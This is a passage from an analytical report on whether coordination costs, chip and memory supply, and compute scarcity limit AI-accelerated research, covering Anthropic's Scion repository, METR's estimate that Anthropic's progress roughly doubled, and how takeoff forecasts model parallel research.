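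The chart also suggests that the pace of merging still depends on people. Newman was surprised to see merges fall at weekends. They also dropped below 1,000 a day during a "quiet week" at the end of July. Agents can run through weekends and holidays, so unless Anthropic deliberately held back changes that week, most merging seems to need somebody at work to start or approve it.

### How much of the speed came from agents?

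Newman compares Scion with a similar project at Google that took more than four years. Google's team was larger, and its project did not include code review or code search, but Newman says Google faced greater challenges. Agents alone therefore can't explain the tenfold difference in time, although Newman agrees such a project would traditionally take years. A team would have to find out what everyone needed, build the system, test it at full scale and then move the company across without interrupting its work.

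Anthropic's engineers also started from more advanced components. They stored the data in existing services, including Google's Spanner database, and had to invent little of the design. Meta had already spent about ten years developing a system for its own shared repository, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Sapling* (2024). The repository held tens of millions of files when Meta (2022) released the part of the system that programmers use directly. The system's server, Mononoke, is now open source, so anyone can study how it works.

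Scion's close resemblance to Mononoke has caused a dispute. In *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke*, sunshowers (2026) says that the likeness extends to the entire data model and describes Scion's changesets as the same concept as Mononoke's. The blogger also reports private confirmation, which outsiders can't check, that the copying was intentional and that some of the same people had worked on both systems.

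typesanitizer, in *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, supports the narrower point. The writer works on source control at the software company Databricks and says that Anthropic took its changesets from Mononoke, adding credit only after the criticism had spread. Other parts of the design, such as giving the server a different role from the user's machine, were already common in very large repositories. Anthropic updated its account two days after publication to say more about the earlier projects.

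An existing design saves years of trial and error, so the five months show how fast a small team with agents can build something that others have already shown to work. Carlini's agents had a similar advantage because they could check their compiler against a finished one. In frontier research there is rarely such a model to copy, though there is for much of the engineering that supports it.

The size of the team may matter as much as its speed. Seven people form 21 pairs, while 70 people form 2,415. If agents let seven people do the work of a much larger group in a few months, which Brooks could not manage on OS/360, the company no longer needs a large group for that job and so doesn't have to make one coordinate better.

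### METR's look inside

None of this shows that Anthropic was building better models faster. METR's November assessment is the best outside evidence on this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

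METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 than 2.

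Unreleased models affect the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The evaluators were not simply confirming what they already believed. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

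Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the overall speedup could plausibly be more than twofold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the indicators in the private report.

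The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but 2 is the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and also requires that AI automation plausibly explain the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

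### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI's share would be 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting those experiments separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

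Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. In this model, a company that increased only its labour would need about 3.5 times as much to double its pace of progress. If it also doubled its computing power, it would need only twice as much labour, so the same acceleration could come from a much smaller contribution by AI.

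The two estimates partly reflect different ways of dividing the credit for progress. If Anthropic bought more experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still helped to cause the extra progress but could not have produced it alone. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. That check might have helped to settle the argument.

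### A finding about bottlenecks that nobody can inspect

METR found that no bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a time limit that Lorica points out. This finding is the most direct evidence available against the sceptics, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, along with important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

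METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and they have some reasons to be cautious. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises their redactions.

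The finding is compatible with considerable friction, since a queue can slow research even if the pace still increases from this year to the next. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". People are still involved at the points where Lambert expects them to be scarce.

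### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Code output per engineer rose eightfold while the pace of progress roughly doubled. If each doubling of code sped up progress by the same percentage, that speedup was only about 26%. The two figures cover different periods, and merges have risen steeply since the code figure was calculated, so the most recent increases in code may have sped up progress even less.

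The gap has simpler explanations than friction. Kwa calculated that the same eightfold rise would speed up research and development to about 1.8 times its usual pace, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and experiments need chips. He did not assume that organisational delays had worsened. METR measured a pace at least as high, so any coordination losses that grew with the volume of code were probably small.

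That calculation already includes existing friction, since the half of a researcher's time that AI did not speed up includes meetings and waiting. The conclusion also depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, there would be a shortfall, and congestion in review and testing could plausibly explain it.

Cotra argues that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it added. The gain seems to have come from making each researcher faster, so it is better evidence about the effect of speeding up individuals than about an organisation of millions of artificial researchers, which would still have to divide the work.

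### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The increase in code extends well beyond one company. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits in 2025 but was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. GitHub was struggling to add capacity fast enough. At Databricks, typesanitizer has had to build safeguards to stop agents from severely slowing the company's Git repositories.

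Controlled studies have found much smaller productivity gains. In early 2025, open-source developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that when some of the same developers took part in a later study, their tasks took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers saved about 4%, and that interval also included no gain. METR believes the true speed-up could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

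METR (2026) surveyed people about the value of their work instead of its volume. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed in the earlier trial. The March 2026 estimate is half the multiplier that Anthropic's researchers reported for their output that month, though the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

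Extra code can fail to reach users when many agents control its release. *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* describes a small case in which six agents worked on separate parts of one product, and each could release its changes to the public. All six began to spend their effort on finding out which version was live, who controlled it and whether another release was under way. After the developers let only the agent responsible for releases publish changes, three tasks finished quickly and two more joined an orderly queue. The account comes from people promoting their own repository design, but reducing the number of workers who must agree is an old remedy.

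### Can the fixes keep up?

Sceptics can fairly say that new delays appeared at every stage. Engineers waited for code, then for reviewers and then for the repository, and Anthropic now counts its systems for building and testing code among the bottlenecks too. Better software can relieve all of these delays, but it is much less clear that it can identify which of a company's thousand new ideas to pursue, and each promising idea still needs an experiment. The remaining delays could therefore become harder to remove as the easier ones are fixed.

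The opposing argument is that agents help remove the bottlenecks they cause. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing bottlenecks, and that this may become their most important skill. Its engineers replaced the company's central repository in months, and the number of merges kept rising while they did it. If organisations fixed every new bottleneck that quickly, bottlenecks would repeatedly delay progress but not stop it.

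For that to continue, repairs have to speed up as the load grows faster. The volume of merged code rose tenfold during the five-month Scion project, and Anthropic does not expect the growth to slow soon. Even if all of Scion's 200-fold saving were available for growth, another year at that rate would use it up. A replacement that again took five months would have to begin little more than six months after the last one was finished. If growth sped up further, the company would soon need agents that could rebuild such systems in weeks.

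## Could chip suppliers and scarce computing power hold AI development back?

Anthropic's engineers could replace Git because they controlled the code, but a company that runs short of chips can't fix the shortage alone, because it depends on many other companies with their own factories, customers and plans. Anthropic accepts that chip fabrication, grid expansion or the bandwidth between chips may limit progress more than intelligence does, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.

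### From a design to a working data centre

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train AI models but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side, and other companies build the packaged chips into servers. The servers need a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

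The lead times below are rough industry norms, and a particular order can take much longer.

| Stage | Typical lead time | Physical causes | Causes that lie between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a new chip | Two years or more | Making and correcting samples | Agreeing with the factory and memory makers on what they can build |
| Adding lithography machines | A year or more | Building, shipping and calibrating them | ASML's order queue, export licences |
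| Processing wafers | About three months | Hundreds of steps in a fixed order | Booking factory time in advance |
| Expanding a memory factory | More than three years | Construction and equipment | The decision to invest, permits |
| Stacking memory and packaging | Weeks to a few months | Bonding and testing | Qualifying each supplier's parts |
| Powering a data centre | Often several years | Transformers and power lines | Connection queues, permits, local opposition |

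Buyers test a supplier's parts before relying on them, a process called qualification. They are slow to accept a new supplier because one faulty memory stack can ruin a package that also holds an expensive processor. AI could analyse the test results in minutes, but buyers would still have to run the parts long enough to see whether they fail.

Planning between firms adds further delays. If five suppliers each have an 80% chance of delivering on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five deliver on time is only about a third. Local politics can stop a project altogether. Opposition from residents caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

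### One scarce part

The scarcest part limits how many AI chips can be finished. If suppliers can provide ten million processors, packaging for nine million and memory for only seven million, doubling the output of processors does not increase the number of finished chips. In 2026, memory was the scarcest part.

In September, Dan Kim of the analysis firm TechInsights explained that AI demand is growing quickly, that expanding a factory takes more than three years, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses far more wafers than the same amount of ordinary memory (Park, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식*, in Korean). Each wafer used for HBM is therefore one fewer for phones and computers. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes the resulting shortages across industries.

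The memory makers expect the shortage to last for years. In July, Samsung said it would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and continue through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix's chief executive also expected 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), and by October the company was forecasting a shortage through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). These companies profit when customers expect scarcity, and SK Hynix had just earned a record $78.3 billion in quarterly revenue. But TechInsights also expects the shortage to last much longer than a few quarters.

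High prices should encourage new factories, and investment is rising. But increasingly complex manufacturing limits how quickly new capacity arrives, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026). Memory makers also remember earlier booms that ended in a glut. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that some investors already feared another by 2028. A factory that takes more than three years to build could open just as prices collapse, so a cautious maker may build less than its customers would like.

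Long contracts reduce that risk. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, which makes a new factory safer to build. But these agreements also make supply less flexible. If an AI developer wanted twice as much memory next quarter because its research had suddenly sped up, most of Samsung's output would already be committed to other customers.

Some of the remaining barriers have little to do with manufacturing. Park reports that the Chinese company CXMT has about 30% of China's market for DRAM, the main kind of working memory, but almost none of North America's. Computers in both places use the same kinds of memory, so trade policy and buyers' trust probably explain much of the difference. CXMT's new capacity will probably go mostly into ordinary memory, so it would help AI developers only indirectly, if it led Korean makers to devote more of their own capacity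 to HBM.

The shortage limits how fast computing power can grow, but AI developers still get more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI companies can also often outbid phone makers for memory, which shifts part of the delay onto other industries.

### Why a company cannot copy its suppliers

An AI company with enough computing power can start another thousand instances of its best researcher in minutes, but doing the same with a chip engineer would not add any lithography machines.

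Even chip engineering will probably be harder to automate than AI research. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that much knowledge of chipmaking passes from master to apprentice. Those people don't work at AI companies, so developers have less data to train AI on. Chip experiments also take place in the physical world, which makes automatic feedback harder to produce.

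Suppliers have separate interests, too. Two copies of a model inside one company can share a goal, but if a memory maker and its customer each use a copy to negotiate, one will push for a higher price and the other for a lower one. The copies could exchange offers in seconds, but the memory maker's owners would still need a credible commitment from the customer to pay for a factory's output before they risked billions on building it.

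AI could still get more out of the existing supply chain. If the share of working chips on each wafer rose from 60% to 75%, a factory would produce 25% more working chips without new machines. This kind of gain runs out as the share approaches 100%. Better scheduling could shorten the time wafers wait between steps, but it would raise yearly output only if the scarcest machines had been standing idle. Better chip designs may offer more, because a factory can often start printing a finished design within weeks, although it then needs many months to print enough chips to matter.

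### Three feedback loops

The main reply is that an intelligence explosion may not need new chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better software, designing better chips, or (with robots) building more factories and chips. They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts both the computing power available and how efficiently software uses it.

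| Feedback loop | Main delays | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to change a factory, then many months to print chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

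Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. They call these numbers very rough, and they set aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The slowest loop, production, is the most likely to accelerate because, unlike research, it can grow by repeating the same work. Chip suppliers' delays may therefore affect when an explosion happens more than whether it happens. In one of the scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and the next acceleration comes only after there are better chips and new factories.

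If the software loop is strong enough (r above 1, in the earlier notation), progress could accelerate long before those factories open. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that software improvements halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Improvements made after the main training run often help more on particular tasks than a fivefold increase in computing power would.

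### Can research labour replace computing power?

The weak point in that reply is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution (σ), which Kwa applied to code and other work. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without more compute. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

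They inferred σ from how companies responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily substitute compute for researchers, it should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. Halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much per employee if σ were 2.58, and the same amount if σ were zero.

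Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They ran the calculation once using raw computing power and once using the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company could run. They included the second measure because researchers may learn little about a 2024 model from a trial that was large in 2018.

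| Data or method | σ, counting raw computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first method implies that labour can easily replace compute, while the second implies that it hardly can. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but most of the negative estimates are too close to zero to distinguish from it. How easily labour can replace compute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, a question that Chan and colleagues also left open.

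The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a ratio of nine to one, though the two may define research differently. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, σ would not change. But if the true ratio shifted over the decade, both results could be wrong. The second result is more vulnerable, because using a constant ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

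### How low the ceiling might be

Even if σ is below 1, progress could become very fast before compute stops it. Suppose labour and compute contribute equally to progress today. With unlimited labour and fixed compute, the greatest possible speed-up is

2^(σ/(1−σ)).

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for a range of values:

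| σ | Greatest speed-up on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would rule out most fast-takeoff scenarios. The value of 0.89 in Whitfill and Wu's last check would allow a speed-up of about 300 times. How far σ is below 1 therefore matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

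Forethought gives several reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automated research might change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, companies redesign their methods around whatever has become plentiful, and AI researchers might do that in weeks.

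Forethought also answers the argument about near-frontier experiments. Over the previous decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. Yet software progress did not slow. The number of researchers grew over the same years, but that should not have helped much if labour cannot replace experiments. Forethought thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

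*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a laboratory with the same total compute but fewer researchers and less time. If that laboratory would make much less progress than today's companies, one with many more researchers, working faster, should make much more. The argument is reasonable, but the gain need not be as large as the loss. With a σ of 0.71, cutting a company's labour to a tenth would make it about four times slower, while multiplying its labour by ten would make it only 2.4 times faster.

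Scarce compute could also slow progress because some discoveries may work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would compound to about eightfold and nearly a hundredfold. If training compute stopped growing, later discoveries of this kind would be of little use until it grew again. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the improvements that help most at large scale need the most compute to find and validate. Small experiments would therefore tend to miss them.

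### Making each experiment count

A company can also make up for scarce chips by choosing its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight research problems, such as selecting training data. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same AI coder ran the experiments for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

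Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time, so its judgement was worth a 2.3-fold increase in compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At the same rate, it would grow sixteenfold in another year, compared with 3.3-fold yearly growth in chips.

However, the tasks favoured the models. Each experiment ran on one chip, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. They also found no newly invented components in any submission. The models' final scores, not adjusted for the compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

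Models also cannot skip most experiments by predicting the results. When asked to forecast scores, they have closed about half the gap in accuracy between a simple guess and the best forecast that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until late 2030.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI self-improvement can sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises total research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% a point. Even that is probably too high, because staff may have overestimated the gain and labour is only one part of research effort.

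However, the threshold depends on how fast software is improving. The calculation assumes a threefold improvement each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the period may understate what the newest models contribute.

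A company could get better measurements by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Compute limits and coordination limits

A shortage of compute and poor coordination can look alike from outside, because in both cases a company adds thousands of agents and gains little. Inside the company, poor coordination shows up as agents repeating work or waiting for one another while chips stand idle. In a compute shortage, agents have useful and distinct experiments ready but no chips to run them on. Better shared tools would help with poor coordination but would do little about a compute shortage.

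Coordination losses also cost less when compute is the tighter limit. Suppose a company has a thousand times its present research labour on the same chips, and poor coordination wastes nine-tenths of it. With labour and compute contributing equally at the start, the effect on the pace of research depends on σ:

| How well labour replaces compute | Speed-up without coordination losses | Speed-up when coordination wastes 90% of the labour |
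|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.71) | 4.9 times | 3.9 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 32 times | 10 times |
| Completely (no need for compute) | 1,000 times | 100 times |

If labour is a poor substitute for compute, losing 90% of the workforce slows research by only a fifth. The company would then have little reason to run so many agents, especially since agents need chips too. At some point, the compute for another agent would do more for research if it were used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

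Agreeing on which experiments to run becomes more important when chips are scarce. If two agents have the same idea, they waste little by both thinking of it, but if both test it, the company uses its chips on the same experiment twice. A company short of chips could therefore manage with fewer agents, but they would still need to agree on what to run next.

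## How do takeoff forecasts count coordination costs?

AI takeoff forecasts rarely count duplicated work, waiting and failed handovers separately. Most combine all such losses into a single discount on research that many workers do in parallel. Others start from a speed-up measured inside a real company, which already reflects that company's losses.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasts now come from the AI Futures Model, which it introduced in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model dec 2025 update* (2025). The model divides software research into three stages. In the first, AI replaces a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI comes to match the best human researcher's research taste, at which point the group calls it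 a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The model accounts for coordination costs most clearly in coding, where it takes the square root of a gain in the number of coders to get the equivalent gain in their speed. If AI gives a company the equivalent of 100 times as many coders, the model treats this as making every coder ten times as fast, which corresponds to a parallelisation exponent (λ) of 0.5. The central estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI gave the equivalent of 1.8 times as many coders, or made each coder 1.34 times as fast.

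The model applies the same square root at every scale, so a million times as many coders would give a thousandfold speed-up. Nobody has tested close to that many agents. The group says that only some of the model's values rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

This discount soon matters less, because coding stops being the scarce input. Once agents can write every experiment the company has chips to run, further gains in coding or in coordination among the coders add little. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, research taste alone drives the acceleration. Better taste gets more out of each experiment without adding anyone to the team, so it requires no extra coordination. These takeoffs happen if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

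With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip production and the option of switching to research that needs less computing power. Lifland also moved the start of takeoff later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and data shortages. Coordination was not among the main reasons for either change.

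### What the November update implies about friction

The group originally estimated the date of automated coding from METR's time horizons, which measure the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly the gain over the old speed doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast as before, the gain is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, which makes them five times as fast as before.

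The new method captures coordination costs better than benchmarks do because it uses engineers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their real work. That speed-up depends on colleagues, review queues and partly documented past decisions, which benchmark tasks usually lack. However, the estimates are only as accurate as the engineers' judgement of their own speed.

The group changed its forecast sharply in November, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They therefore went back to the simulated futures and kept only those that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.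 The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May, because progress in those futures had been accelerating less steeply.

Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

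Selecting futures in this way indirectly tests the assumptions about friction. A simulated company that lost most of its extra labour to poor coordination would have been less likely to reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the selection tends to exclude it. But better research taste or more useful code would also produce that speed-up, and the group reached no firm conclusion about where its model had gone wrong. The test also covers only today's organisations, in which people direct the agents, and provides little evidence about millions of AI researchers working together.

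The update also depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. If the true pace were only 1.3 times the old one, the low figure METR allowed for, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model leaves out the full coding automation and superhuman taste that produce the AI Futures Model's fastest takeoffs. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development was late 2032. Most simulations still ended with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The forecast is from February, before METR had measured the acceleration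 at Anthropic.

### Forethought's estimates

Before his work for Forethought, Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, which included an explicit "parallelisation penalty" on research. But it also assumed that when AI took over a task, the people who had done it could move to other work without delay. The model's median estimate of the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them was 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

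Forethought's later work begins at full automation of AI research, when no people are left to reassign. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the industry's recent annual progress from better software and more computing power combined.

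In this kind of forecast, coordination costs affect both the initial jump in speed and the growth that follows. Eth and Davidson's cautious guess about the initial jump implies a λ well below 0.5, so it allows for heavier losses from crowding or a shortage of chips than the square root in the AI Futures Model does.

For the growth that follows, the forecasts rely on r, which already includes the friction of past human research. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to be driven mainly by efficiency gains, which let a company run more researchers on the same chips, while the AI Futures Project expects it to be driven mainly by better research taste. A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would therefore slow the explosion Forethought expects more than the one the AI Futures Project expects.

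### Do the models have a ceiling?

Trammell claims that earlier models set no upper limit on the gains from parallel research. This is true of the standard growth equation and of the square root that the AI Futures Model applies to coders.

Before Trammell wrote, some forecasters had already set a limit on what extra labour alone could achieve with a fixed number of chips. In the AI Futures Model, even an infinite number of coders could run only a finite number of experiments on a given stock of chips. Forethought's work on compute bottlenecks also includes a maximum speed-up.

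But Trammell describes a different limit, one that would remain even if a company could add unlimited chips and labour to its research. In these earlier models, progress could then become arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's model it could not, because the company would also need tools for dividing the work and combining the results.

### How much does λ change the timing?

In the standard equation, each doubling of software quality multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(λ−β). If the first doubling takes time T and every later one is shorter by the same proportion, the whole endless series finishes after

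T / (1 − 2^(−(λ−β))).

Suppose β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, and the first doubling takes two months (T). The series then finishes in about one year (6.3T) if λ is 0.75, and about two and a half years (15T) if λ is 0.6. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 1.68 in the first case and 1.52 in the second. This modest difference in friction more than doubles the time the series takes, but it doesn't prevent the explosion.

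An endless series of doublings would make the software infinitely good, which is an artefact of the formula. With λ at 0.75 and a first doubling of two months, the fortieth would take less than two hours, too little time for most experiments. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero.

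Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months, and successive generations make the software two, four and eight times better. After 18 months the software is 64 times better. The improvements keep growing, but the total improvement is finite at every date.

It is more useful to forecast how long the software takes to improve by a large but finite amount. The table gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, when β is 0.5.

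| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 84% | 5.2T | 6.3T |
| 0.65 | 90% | 6.5T | 10T |
| 0.6 | 93% | 7.5T | 15T |
| 0.55 | 97% | 8.6T | 29T |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10T | Never |
| 0.4 | 107% | 14T | Never |

Lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.6 makes the thousandfold improvement take only 44% longer, because most of the extra delay comes after that point. Even at 0.5, where progress no longer accelerates, the improvement takes less than twice as long as at 0.75. If a thousandfold improvement were enough to reach superintelligence, it would matter little in practice whether the series ever ended.

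Greater friction also lengthens the first doubling, a larger effect that these figures leave out. Suppose automation gives a company a thousand times as much research labour. Research then speeds up by a factor of about 178 if λ is 0.75, but only 63 if λ is 0.6. If the first doubling takes two months when λ is 0.75, it takes about 5.6 months when λ is 0.6. The thousandfold improvement then takes about three and a half years instead of ten months. In this example, friction delays takeoff more by shrinking the initial jump than by weakening the feedback loop that follows.

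If an organisation grows a thousandfold at once, the value of λ over that whole jump therefore matters more than its value for the next doubling. Past research is least useful for estimating λ over such a jump, because no field has ever expanded so quickly.

### Naam's weaker loop

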